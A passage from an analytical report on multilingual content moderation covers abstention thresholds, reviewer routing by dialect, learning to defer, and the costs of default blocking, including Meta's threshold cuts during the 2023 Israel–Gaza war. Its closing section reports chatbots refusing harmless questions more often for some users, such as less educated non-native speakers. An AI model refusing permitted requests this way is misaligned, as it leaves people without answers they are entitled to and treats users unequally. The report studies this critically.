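| Violating posts expected among them | 286 | 14 | 0 |
| Labels in a better plan | 20,000 | 10,000 | None bought |
| Violating posts expected among them | 200 | 100 | 60 a month, from review |
| Cost | $6,000 | $3,000 | $600 a month |

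Every language needs the same minimum number of labels, however many people use it. Allocating labels by traffic gives Indonesian more than three times that minimum and leaves the other two languages without a guarantee.

Labels beyond that minimum save the most review time in the language with the most posts. With 200 violating posts instead of 82, the operator can base the lower threshold on their fourth-lowest score instead of the lowest, which usually narrows the abstention band. If this cuts abstention by one percentage point, reviewers have 100,000 fewer Indonesian posts to check each month, which saves 1,000 hours. The same cut in Swahili would save 50 hours.

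There are so few Luganda posts that one person could review them all in 60 hours a month. Buying 10,000 labels would cost as much as five months of that review and would require more posts than are written in Luganda in a month. The operator can therefore have the classifier abstain on every Luganda post and keep the reviewers' decisions as labels. After about six weeks, the labels should include 82 violating posts, and the operator can set a first threshold once other Luganda speakers have checked a sample of the decisions.

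The plan depends heavily on the assumed 1% violation rate. If only 0.3% of Swahili posts violate the policy, finding 82 violating posts takes about 27,000 labels and costs $8,200, nearly the whole budget. If the operator accepted a miss rate of up to 10% in Swahili, it would need only 40 violating posts, or about 13,300 labels. The operator should therefore label the first thousand or so posts in each language before dividing up the rest of the money.

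## Sending abstained items to people or other systems

Abstention helps a language or dialect only if the fallback makes fewer mistakes on the abstained posts than the classifier would have made. To check this, the operator needs trusted labels for a sample of each group's abstained posts, so it can compare the fallback's error rate with the rate the classifier would have had if forced to decide. Average accuracy isn't enough, because abstained posts tend to be harder than others for both people and models.

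### Moderators by language

The largest platforms must publish how many of their moderators work in each official EU language. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The moderator counts are easy to misread, partly because someone who speaks three languages can count three times. Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English, though only 4% work exclusively in it, and it also uses its Spanish and Portuguese speakers for content from outside the EU. YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining the term. In an earlier set of reports, the category included people who review content without language, such as images, according to INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, so those moderators would not help with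 an ambiguous post in Latvian.

Some languages have no moderators. Kroet (2024) reported in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, but none for Maltese or Irish. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* reports that millions of EU users of smaller platforms, including X, post in languages that no moderator covers.

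Moderator counts alone don't reflect workload, so the same study compared them with the amount of content in each language. Relative to content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on X. The Media Leader, reporting on the study, said X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although it had 78 times as many Italian posts. In late 2023, only two of X's 2,294 EU moderators had Italian as their primary language, according to the Daily Dot.

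Tonneau and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much exposure to hate speech such staffing can prevent. A model ranked tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much engagement they got in the first ten minutes, and moderators worked down the list. With the staffing X reported in 2023, this prevented 24.5% of users' exposure to hate speech, averaged over six languages. The reduction was meaningful in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". Preventing most of the exposure would have taken about 1,000 moderators in German and at least ten times as many in Arabic, because the volume of tweets and the quality of the models differed between the languages.

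The simulation applied staffing from an EU report to tweets worldwide, so it may leave out moderators who work elsewhere. It also assumed a slower review process than platforms probably use. Even so, preventing 80% of the exposure would have cost about $21 million a year for German, 1.3% of the company's global revenue for English, and 7.9% of revenue for all eight languages in the study.

### Two languages with the same abstention rate

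Suppose a classifier abstains on 20% of posts in each of two languages, and each reviewer on duty can check 600 posts a day.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Abstained per day | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Reviewers on duty each day | 4 | 2 |
| Posts they can review per day | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Backlog after one day | 0 | 800 |
| Backlog after seven days | 0 | 5,600 |
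| Wait for a post that joins the queue after seven days | Less than a day | 4.7 days |

After 30 days, language B has 24,000 posts waiting, and a new post waits 20 days. The classifier's error and abstention rates don't measure this backlog or delay.

Many operators would set a time limit to stop the queue growing. If the system automatically blocks or allows any post that has waited 24 hours, this default eventually decides 800 of every 2,000 abstained posts in language B. Under the same written policy, people then review every abstained post in language A but only 60% in B.

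Two more reviewers would solve the problem. Otherwise, the operator could narrow the abstention band in B until the classifier abstains on 12% of posts, and accept more automatic errors. Sorting the queue as Tonneau and colleagues did also reduces harm if posts stay visible while they wait, because reviewers see the most dangerous ones first. But if the system hides posts until review, the same order keeps the posts most likely to be acceptable hidden longest.

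### When the reviewer speaks another dialect

A reviewer who officially covers a language may not understand the dialect of a post. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua for *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025). It surveyed 562 frequent social media users and interviewed moderators, company representatives and activists, among others.

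They found that platforms often ask moderators from one country to review posts from a whole region, including posts in dialects they don't speak, and that this leads to many errors. Some words mean different things in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, so a Tunisian moderator could misread a Moroccan joke as an insult. Some moderators with only basic English also have to review English posts from around the world.

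Quechua is a group of related languages with about 10 million speakers, mainly in Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia. Some users told the researchers that they posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because Quechua posts often went unmoderated. The lack of moderation gave them more freedom, but it would also leave someone abused in Quechua unprotected.

Moderators in all four languages work in poor conditions. Four outsourcing companies, Teleperformance, Majorel, Sama and Concentrix, dominate the market. Elswah and colleagues describe moderators as often overworked and underpaid, with long hours of disturbing content, few breaks and little psychological support. Moderators generally have strict quotas, so they have little time to look up an unfamiliar phrase. An operator that sends more posts to the same team without hiring makes these conditions worse.

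This evidence shows what goes wrong but not how often. The Tamil evidence, for example, drew on a survey of 147 users and 17 interviews, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lost in Translation*. An operator still has to measure its own reviewers' error rate by having native speakers of each dialect recheck a sample of their decisions.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, avoids the mismatch by giving moderators content in their native language. Its users seem largely satisfied, but Elswah and colleagues are unsure whether the approach would work on a much larger platform.

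Matching reviewers to dialects can reduce errors even without new hires. Suppose Moroccan and Tunisian reviewers each misjudge 10% of abstained posts in their own dialect and 25% in the other. Each dialect has 1,000 abstained posts a day, and the Moroccan reviewers can check 1,200 posts while the Tunisian reviewers can check 800. Assigning posts at random would lead to about 350 errors a day. If reviewers took posts in their own dialect first, and the Moroccan reviewers then checked the remaining 200 Tunisian posts, there would be about 230.

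| Assignment | Errors on Moroccan posts | Errors on Tunisian posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 160 | 190 | 350 |
| Matched to dialect where possible | 100 | 130 | 230 |

Matching posts to reviewers by dialect cuts errors by a third. Tunisian posts still have a higher error rate, because 200 of them go to Moroccan reviewers. Language identification software often misidentifies dialects, so the operator should also let reviewers pass a post they don't understand to a colleague.

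### Learning when to defer, and to whom

If the classifier would misjudge only 20% of those 200 Tunisian posts, sending them to Moroccan reviewers makes the result worse. A confidence threshold can't detect this, because it considers only the classifier's uncertainty. "Learning to defer" trains the system to consider the reviewer's likely errors as well. It minimises

Σ [(1 − *sᵢ*) · *Mᵢ* + *sᵢ* · (*Hᵢ* + *r*)]

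where *sᵢ* is 1 if the system sends post *i* to a reviewer and 0 if it doesn't, *Mᵢ* is the loss from the model's verdict, *Hᵢ* the loss from the reviewer's, and *r* the cost of a review. The training data must therefore include reviewers' decisions as well as the correct labels. The system learns to defer posts on which people do better by more than the cost of asking them.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. They showed that ordinary abstention is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every item. In tests on criminal justice and health data with simulated decision-makers, learning to defer could make the combined system more accurate and less biased, even when the decision-makers were biased.

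Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) extended the idea to choosing among several reviewers in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*. They tested it on offensive tweets, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy depended on whether a tweet was in African American English. Their system learned which reviewers to ask, and its final decisions were more accurate and fairer than those of the comparison methods. It also did better than those methods with labels from real crowdworkers.

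The main difficulty is getting enough data on each reviewer. If a reviewer has misjudged three of 20 Tunisian posts, the 95% interval for their error rate runs from about 5% to 36%, which is too wide to tell a good reviewer from a poor one. Grouping reviewers by native dialect gives more data per estimate. The labels used to score reviewers must also come from people who know the dialect, or the system will learn to send posts to reviewers who misread it in the same way as the annotators. The operator also has to limit how many posts each person gets, or the few reviewers who know a dialect well will have the longest queues.

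### Showing reviewers an uncertain verdict

Sargeant and colleagues propose "selective friction" as an alternative to abstention. When a classifier abstains, the reviewer gets the post without a verdict. With selective friction, the reviewer always sees the verdict, and sees a warning only when confidence is low. The warning should prompt a closer look.

Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge that people often rely too much on a model's advice and struggle to interpret confidence scores. Suppose a reviewer working alone would judge 80% of abstained posts correctly and the classifier 60%, and the reviewer defers to the classifier in a quarter of their disagreements, regardless of which is right. The reviewer's accuracy then falls from 80% to 75% (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60%). For a reviewer who doesn't know the dialect and is right only half the time, the same advice raises accuracy to 52.5%. The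 advice therefore helps weak reviewers more, unless good reviewers can tell when the classifier is likely to be right.

Sargeant and colleagues give legal and conceptual arguments, not an experiment. The closest experimental evidence comes from Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*. They gave 600 people one of three tasks, with 200 people per task:

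- naming a person's occupation from a photo shown for one second (20 options, grouped by the person's age)
- naming a person's occupation from a short biography (10 options, grouped by gender)
- naming the emotion in a recorded voice (eight options, grouped by the speaker's gender).

For each task, 50 people answered without help, and three other groups of 50 saw prediction sets, which are shortlists of possible answers from a model. One group got ordinary conformal sets, which contain the right answer 90% of the time on average. Another got sets with equalized coverage, which meet the 90% target separately for each age group or gender. The third got "average-*k*" sets, which are designed to have the lowest error at a fixed average length. Each person answered 50 questions after some practice, which gave 30,000 answers in all.

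The table shows odds ratios, so 1.34 means the odds of a correct answer were 34% higher with help than without it. The disparity is the largest odds ratio in a task divided by the smallest, so 1 means every group benefited equally.

| Task and group | Ordinary sets | Equalized coverage | Average-*k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos: younger | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| Photos: middle-aged | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
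| Photos: older | 1.08 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Photos: age unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| **Photos: disparity** | **1.26** | **1.51** | **1.11** |
| Biographies: women | 1.46 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Biographies: men | 1.63 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| **Biographies: disparity** | **1.12** | **1.33** | **1.34** |
| Voices: women | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| Voices: men | 1.36 | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| **Voices: disparity** | **1.01** | **1.28** | **1.02** |

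Equalized coverage increased the disparity in all three tasks. Reaching the coverage target for a group on which the model performs poorly requires longer shortlists, which are less useful. In the photo task, the largest difference in average shortlist length between age groups rose from 0.75 options with ordinary shortlists to 3.16 with equalized ones. With equalized shortlists, participants did slightly worse on photos of older people than they did without help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

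Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the sets equally long for every group instead. They base this on a correlation across the experiments, but some of their results don't fit it. In the biography task, the average-*k* sets were almost equally long for women and men but produced a disparity of 1.34. In the photo task, the average-*k* sets differed more in length between groups than the ordinary sets did, but produced less disparity. The experiments are therefore better evidence against equalized coverage than for equal length.

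The result applies only partly to moderation. A shortlist of three occupations rules out 17 others, but a set containing both "violating" and "acceptable" rules out nothing. When there are only two labels and no set is empty, groups with the same average set size also have the same abstention rate. In the earlier two-language example, equal abstention rates left up 320 more violating posts in language B.

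The participants also decided every item, while moderators often see only the items on which the classifier abstained. The findings apply more directly to selective friction, where people make every decision with the model's help. In either case, a guarantee about the model's output doesn't cover the decisions people make using it, so the operator has to measure each group's error rate after review.

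### Translating posts into English

If an operator has no reviewers for a language, it can translate abstained posts into English and run an English classifier. In the earlier table of error rates, the classifier missed 12% of violating posts in English and 30% in Moroccan Arabic. Suppose it works as well on faithful translations as on original English, and misses every violation that the translation obscures. Translating first then catches more violations than classifying the Moroccan Arabic directly if the translation preserves at least 80% of them (0.70 / 0.88).

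A good translation system might well achieve that on standard Arabic, but slang, insults and mixed languages are harder. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check a test set, and even there 11% of the translated requests had problems. Translation can also create false alarms. For example, translating a reclaimed word as an English slur removes the cue that made the post acceptable.

Giving the translation to an English-speaking reviewer doesn't solve this. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* describes a survey in which people read Mandarin posts, either in the original or in English translation, and judged whether they broke Facebook's rules. English-speaking reviewers differed from native speakers in how harmful they judged the translated posts to be. If reviewers have to work from translations, the operator should also show them the original and let them ask a native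 speaker about a doubtful word.

### A larger model as second reader

On some platforms, a larger model is too slow or expensive to run on every post, but the platform could run it on just the abstained ones. Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on random tweets in eight languages, giving it a definition of hate speech and one tweet at a time. It caught most of the hate speech only by also flagging many acceptable tweets. The models they tested did especially badly in non-European languages. GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, so an operator should repeat the test with a current one.

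A model with low precision on random tweets may still be useful as a second reader, because violations are much more common among abstained posts. Suppose a model catches 90% of violating posts and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones. If 0.29% of posts are violations, as in that study, only about 5% of its flags are correct. If 15% are violations, as among the abstained posts in this report's first example, 76% of its flags would be correct. The real figure would probably be lower, since abstained posts are harder to judge.

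A larger model is not always better, either. In the test by Abdullahi and colleagues, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard did much better than the larger one when both the rules and the conversations were in African languages.

The second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each misses 30% of violating posts in a language. If their errors are unrelated, only 9% of violating posts get past both models. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 19.5% get past both, so the second model misses about two-thirds of the posts the first one missed.

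The two models are likely to make errors on the same items if both learned from the same web text or from translations of the same English datasets. Both can learn, for example, to treat the word "gay" as a warning sign. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) argues that more data alone wouldn't solve the problem for languages with few resources. Language models and the steps that prepare text for them are designed around English, and are poorly suited to languages that express much of their meaning through word endings or that people mix with other languages. Two companies' models can share these weaknesses even if they were trained on entirely different data.

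Agreement between two such models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. To measure how much their errors overlap, the operator can take the first model's known errors in each language and count how many the second corrects. The operator also has to count how many of the first model's correct verdicts the second would overturn.

### Choosing a fallback for each group

The operator can compare the options by running them all on the same labelled sample. The following figures are invented and assume 1,000 abstained posts in Moroccan Arabic and a cost of $0.10 per review.

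| Fallback | Wrong decisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the classifier's verdict | 350 | $0 |
| Translate, then use an English classifier | 300 | $1 |
| Larger model | 250 | $2 |
| Reviewer who speaks another dialect | 250 | $100 |
| Larger model, with a Moroccan reviewer for the 400 posts it is least sure of | 138 | $42 |
| Moroccan reviewer | 100 | $100 |
| Majority of three Moroccan reviewers | 28 | $300 |

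Here the reviewer who speaks another dialect makes as many mistakes as the larger model and costs 50 times as much. Combining the larger model with Moroccan reviewers produces fewer errors than that reviewer at less than half the cost, and it removes 60% of the posts from the review queue. Having Moroccan reviewers check every post would prevent another 38 errors for an extra $58, or about $1.50 per error.

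The last row assumes that the three reviewers make unrelated mistakes. Tonneau and colleagues recommend several independent reviews, training and clear guidelines. Without clear guidelines, the gain may be much smaller, as the conflicting reviews of the post with reclaimed Arabic slurs suggest. Three reviews per post also triple the workload, so the backlog in language B would grow by 4,800 posts a day instead of 800.

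The best fallback can differ between languages. In a language with many good reviewers, people may be able to review every abstained post. In a language with only one reviewer, the operator might use a larger model first and save that person's time for appeals and the posts where the model's confidence is lowest. Before choosing a fallback, the operator should split each option's errors into false positives and misses, because two options with 250 errors each could harm different people.

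## Counting the cost of caution by default

An operator with no good reviewer or second system for a language can still block, hold or restrict everything the classifier abstains on. This fallback needs no staff and leaves little abuse in public view, but it harms users, mainly those who posted something acceptable. The operator can overlook this harm because it sees little of it unless it looks for it.

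### The account sheet

| Entry | Who is affected | How an operator can count it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | Authors and their readers | Native speakers recheck a random sample of blocked posts |
| Delay | Authors of acceptable posts that the system holds | Hours held, with news and urgent messages counted separately |
| Lost reach | Accounts whose posts the system demotes | Views, compared with similar accounts that it left alone |
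| Appeals | Authors who contest a decision | Appeals filed, share upheld, and share of authors with no way to appeal |
| Self-censorship | Authors who hold back, and their readers | Surveys, and posting rates after a removal |
| Account penalties | Authors with several removals | Restrictions and suspensions that rest on wrong removals |
| Harm prevented | Targets of abuse and bystanders | Extra violations caught, weighted by the views each would have had |

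One wrongful removal can add to several of these entries. Meta's platforms normally put a "strike" on an account for each violation and restrict the account more as strikes accumulate. Someone who publishes ten acceptable posts a day has a 13% chance of at least one wrongful removal in a week if the false-alarm rate is 0.2%, and 76% if it is 2%. A person who always writes in a dialect the classifier misclassifies faces a higher false-alarm rate than average, and so collects strikes faster.

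### What a looser rule buys

Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day and 1% of them violate its policy. The operator is considering a rule that would block posts more readily. It would catch 85% of violating posts instead of 60%, but it would also wrongly block 2% of acceptable posts instead of 0.2%.

| | Tight rule | Looser rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts caught | 6,000 | 8,500 | +2,500 |
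| Violating posts missed | 4,000 | 1,500 | −2,500 |
| Acceptable posts removed | 1,980 | 19,800 | +17,820 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 25% | 70% | |

The looser rule makes about seven extra wrongful removals for each extra violation it catches. It is therefore worthwhile only if a missed violation does more than seven times as much harm as a wrongful removal. With the losses used earlier, 10 for a miss and 4 for a false alarm, a missed violation does only two and a half times as much harm.

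The two rules give different decisions on 20,320 posts. On the same scale, allowing all of these posts has a loss of 25,000, blocking them all has a loss of 71,280, and sending them all to accurate reviewers has a loss of 20,320. Review is the best choice, but it requires 34 people who each check 600 posts a day. If the operator can't find that many reviewers, leaving these posts up does less harm than blocking them.

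That conclusion depends on how common violations are and how well the classifier works in the language. The next table adds two cases. One is a crisis in which 5% of posts violate the policy, and the other is a dialect in which the looser rule raises detection only from 50% to 70% and raises false alarms from 0.6% to 6%.

| Situation | Extra violations caught | Extra wrongful removals | Wrongful removals per extra violation |
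|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of posts violate | 2,500 | 17,820 | 7 |
| 5% violate | 12,500 | 17,100 | 1.4 |
| 1% violate, poorly read dialect | 2,000 | 53,460 | 27 |
| 5% violate, poorly read dialect | 10,000 | 51,300 | 5 |

At 1.4 wrongful removals per violation, blocking does less harm than allowing. A surge in abuse is therefore a good argument for temporary caution, but that argument can fail if the classifier performs poorly on the dialect. In October 2023 Meta reported such a surge in a region where its Arabic classifiers were probably weak, according to an earlier outside review.

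### Israel and Gaza, October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people and took about 240 hostages. Israel's military campaign in response had killed more than 18,000 people in Gaza by mid-December. People on both sides used Facebook and Instagram to document events, and others used them to make threats and celebrate deaths.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, from December 2023, describes how Meta responded to a surge in violent and graphic content by lowering the confidence its classifiers needed before removing a post. According to the Board, the change covered Meta's policies on violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment. It applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. Meta accepted more wrongful removals in return for fewer missed violations at a time when it had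 limited capacity for human review.

The percentages come from a Wall Street Journal report, which Ynetnews summarizes in *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. According to that report, comments in the region had increased five- to tenfold, and Meta cut the threshold for acting on them from 80% to 40%. Meta was satisfied with the results in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violating comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, so it cut the threshold there again, to 25%. A spokesperson said that more comments there broke the rules, so matching the results elsewhere required a lower threshold. The BBC later obtained internal messages, quoted in *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*, in which an engineer worried about "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta confirmed the measure to the BBC and defended it as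 a response to a "spike in hateful content".

If the scores were calibrated, Meta's reason would not justify a lower threshold, because a comment with a 25% chance of breaking the rules is probably acceptable wherever it comes from.

But scores learned in calmer times can be too low in a crisis. If violations become more common and nothing else changes, every comment's odds of being a violation rise by the same factor. For a comment scored 0.40 to have an 80% chance of breaking the rules, the odds must have risen sixfold, and for one scored 0.25, twelvefold. If 1% of comments broke the rules before the war, those increases would mean that about 6% and 11%, respectively, broke them during it. Reviewing a random sample of comments could have shown whether violations were that common.

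War also changes what acceptable comments look like. People post grief, anger, flags and pictures of the dead, all of which can resemble violations to a classifier. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* examined one case in which the hidden comment contained only those emojis. Meta replied that it hid the flag only in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules, and that it had no separate standard for the Palestinian flag.

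Meta's change extended automatic action to comments scored between 0.25 and 0.80. An operator with an abstention band could have sent those comments to a human reviewer instead.

### What the Board and Human Rights Watch found

The *Al-Shifa Hospital* case concerned an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. The classifier removed it, and the system automatically rejected the user's appeal because the classifier was highly confident. No person reviewed the video at either stage. After the Oversight Board took the case, Meta restored the video with a warning screen. It conceded that it couldn't tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rules prohibited. It also conceded that it should have left the video up even if organs were visible, because the user was raising awareness.

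The Board thought the lower threshold may have contributed to this error. But the classifier was highly confident, so the system might have removed the video under the old threshold too. If so, a wider abstention band would not have caught the mistake, but a person deciding the appeal could have.

In the companion case, Meta removed a Facebook video of an Israeli woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. The Oversight Board agreed that removing such footage to protect hostages was the right default at first. Meta later decided to allow the footage when people shared it to condemn the attack or call for the hostages' release. The Board overturned the removal because of that change and because Meta had taken too long to make it.

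The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions that favour safety. It objected to applying them to posts that condemn or document possible war crimes, since removing such posts can also deprive people on the ground of information they need to stay safe. Meta had withheld strikes for some automatic removals, which the Board considered helpful but insufficient. On 11 December, more than nine weeks after the attack, the thresholds were still below their earlier levels.

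In a letter to United Nations experts, Meta (2024) acknowledged that such measures can limit harmless or even helpful content, and said it aimed to keep them "time limited and proportionate". It had also relaxed some automatic spam limits to avoid restricting legitimate users, and given people in the region tools to lock their profiles and delete comments in bulk. Those tools protect targeted users without removing anyone's post from the rest of the platform.

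Human Rights Watch (2023) collected the largest set of individual complaints. It asked people on Instagram, X and TikTok, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, to send examples of censorship about Israel and Palestine from any point of view. It reviewed 1,285 reports and judged that 1,050 showed unjustified removals or restrictions of peaceful content on Facebook and Instagram. In all but one of those 1,050 cases, the content supported Palestine.

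That ratio doesn't measure how Meta treated the two sides, because the people who responded were not a random sample of users. Human Rights Watch warns against reading the cases as representative. Most of the content was in English, and the rule Meta cited most often was its spam policy, which wasn't among the four with lower thresholds. The report is therefore strong evidence that Meta wrongly restricted many people, but weak evidence about how much the lower thresholds contributed.

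It is more useful for its details about how moderation affects users, which platforms rarely publish. In over 300 cases, more than a quarter of the total, the user couldn't appeal because the appeal button was missing or didn't work. Restrictions on commenting or sharing lasted from 24 hours to three months. Some users stopped expressing opinions about the war, and others misspelled words to get past the filters. One user didn't appeal a removal for fear of attracting Meta's attention, so even a complete count of appeals would have missed that mistaken removal.

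Many users also suspected that Instagram was secretly showing their posts to fewer people, but they could seldom prove it. *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (The Markup, 2024) tested this with 82 new accounts and 14 existing ones, and found that Instagram heavily demoted nongraphic images of war and hid comments without telling the commenter.

The BBC measured engagement (comments, reactions and shares) on Facebook pages in the years before and after the attack. Engagement fell by 77% for 20 news organisations in the Palestinian territories, but rose by 37% for 20 Israeli ones and by nearly 100% for 30 Arabic-language ones based elsewhere. The rise for Arabic-language organisations elsewhere suggests that language alone doesn't explain the fall. Meta replied that pages posting exclusively about the war were more likely to lose engagement, and denied deliberately suppressing any particular voice.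 Lower thresholds for hiding Instagram comments can't explain a change on Facebook pages, so this evidence, too, concerns Meta's treatment of the war as a whole.

### What changed afterwards

Meta told the BBC in December 2024 that it had reversed the policy changes from the start of the war, but did not say when. By then it had also reduced the penalty for some removals. It now removes unclear references to the violent events and ideologies in its most serious category without a strike, according to Meta (2024). In November 2024 it launched a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect, which it expects to reduce errors (Meta, 2025). In the same update it dropped work on tracking attacks by the characteristic they target, such as religion or sexual orientation, citing limited resources, so it can't tell which groups its caution protects.

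Meta made the larger change in January 2025, when it raised its confidence requirements and began relying more on users' reports. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) stated that enforcement mistakes in the United States had since fallen by more than 75%.

Social Media Today objects, correctly, that a platform that removes less will make fewer mistakes, but this may not explain the whole improvement. Automatic removals fell by about half after the change. If removals in the United States fell by the same proportion, a 75% drop in mistakes means the share of removals that were wrong also halved.

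Later in 2025 Meta began to publish precision, the share of its removals that were correct. It estimates this by having people relabel a sample of removed content (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), precision was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. By the end of June 2026 the averages were about 91% and 92% (Meta, *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026). The improvement was not steady, because a bug briefly more than doubled false positives in late 2025 (Meta, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). The precision figures are global averages, so they can't show whether people who write in Palestinian Arabic benefited as much as Americans did.

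Evidence on harm is mixed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports the counts. Because total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, comparing rates per million comments is fairer than comparing counts.

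| | Comments before | Comments after | Per million before | Per million after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 800 | 1,400 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 3,100 | 5,400 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 7,100 | 7,100 |

The rates of threats and hate rose by about two-thirds, while harassment didn't change. But the politicians received four times as many threats, and the number is what matters to the person being threatened. The study can't isolate the effect of the higher thresholds, because Meta also loosened some of its rules and began recommending more political content at the same time, the country had a new government, and the language models that sorted the comments were right only about 79% of the time. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) carries Meta's response that the prevalence of hateful conduct across its platforms did not increase in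 2025. Both could be true, since abuse of politicians is a small part of what people see on Facebook.

### When nothing is blocked

If a language has no working classifier, all 10,000 daily violating posts in the worked example would stay up until someone reported them. There would also be no automatic false positives, which can look like respect for free speech. The tight rule would catch 6,000 of the violating posts and wrongly remove 1,980 others, or about one for every three violations caught. If a classifier of that quality exists, moving from no blocking to the tight rule would therefore add far fewer wrongful removals per extra violation caught than moving from the tight rule to a looser one.

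In May 2021, during an outbreak of fighting between Israel and Hamas, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, according to an independent review by BSR, a human rights consultancy. Meta had commissioned the review at the Oversight Board's suggestion. The review also found that Meta had recently lost Hebrew-speaking staff and moderators. For both reasons, Meta left more violations up in Hebrew. In Arabic, it made more wrongful removals and penalties per user. Wrongful strikes reduced the visibility of some accounts and remained in place for users who didn't appeal.

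BSR gave two likely reasons for the errors in Arabic. The classifiers were probably less accurate in Palestinian Arabic than in other dialects, partly because they had learned from moderators who didn't know the dialect well. Meta may not have sent posts to reviewers who understood it. Both kinds of error occurred in both languages. Meta also left up incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas, and it wrongly removed posts by Israelis. BSR found no sign of intentional bias, but concluded that Meta's policies and practices affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently.

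The comparison is limited because BSR had no figures for how common violations were in each country, so it couldn't say how much enforcement would have been right. Missed violations are also harder to count than wrongful removals, because posts that stay up don't lead to appeals.

Meta built a Hebrew classifier after the review, but in October 2023 Meta admitted internally that it wasn't using the classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked data, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. Meta applied opposite defaults that month. It let Hebrew comments through because it had too little evidence to trust its classifier, but in the Palestinian territories, where it also had reason to doubt its classifier, it acted on comments scored as 75% likely to be acceptable. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, reported hundreds of examples of incitement in Hebrew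 that were still online.

Meta later added moderators for Hebrew. In 2024 the Guardian reported from internal documents that the company had no measure of "policy precision" for enforcement in Hebrew (excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*). Meta answered that it had several ways to check accuracy, including Hebrew-speaking reviewers. That October, 12 civil society organisations still complained in a joint letter, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), of both too much moderation of content about Palestine and too little moderation of hostile speech in Hebrew.

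The problem also affects widely spoken languages. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) describes internal Facebook documents showing that moderators in India never flagged anti-Muslim hate speech from a Hindu nationalist group linked to Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Facebook lacked moderators and filters for Hindi and Bengali, two of the most widely spoken languages in the world. The same documents show that Facebook failed to stop hate speech against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. New America's *Meta's Missteps* quotes an internal slideshow from 2021, according to which missing classifiers and too little human support made "most of our integrity systems" much less effective outside the United States.

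An operator that counts only wrongful removals would conclude that Hindi was its best-served language in that period. To measure missed violations too, someone has to search for them in a random sample of the posts that stayed up, in every language.

### Caution in chatbots

A chatbot that refuses when it is unsure also blocks by default. Its user doesn't lose an audience, as someone whose post is blocked does, but goes without an answer and usually has no way to appeal.

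Refusals can depend on who seems to be asking. In 2024, Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave three chatbots ordinary factual questions, each preceded by a short description of the user. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of the questions when the user was a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% with no description. These refusals were errors, because the questions were harmless. In the same year, Victoria Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 more often refused requests for forbidden information when the user was young, female or Asian American. Some of those requests should have been refused, so the gap could reflect too much caution towards some users or too little towards others. All these models are old, and real users rarely introduce themselves this way, but chatbots with memory of earlier conversations can pick up the same details.

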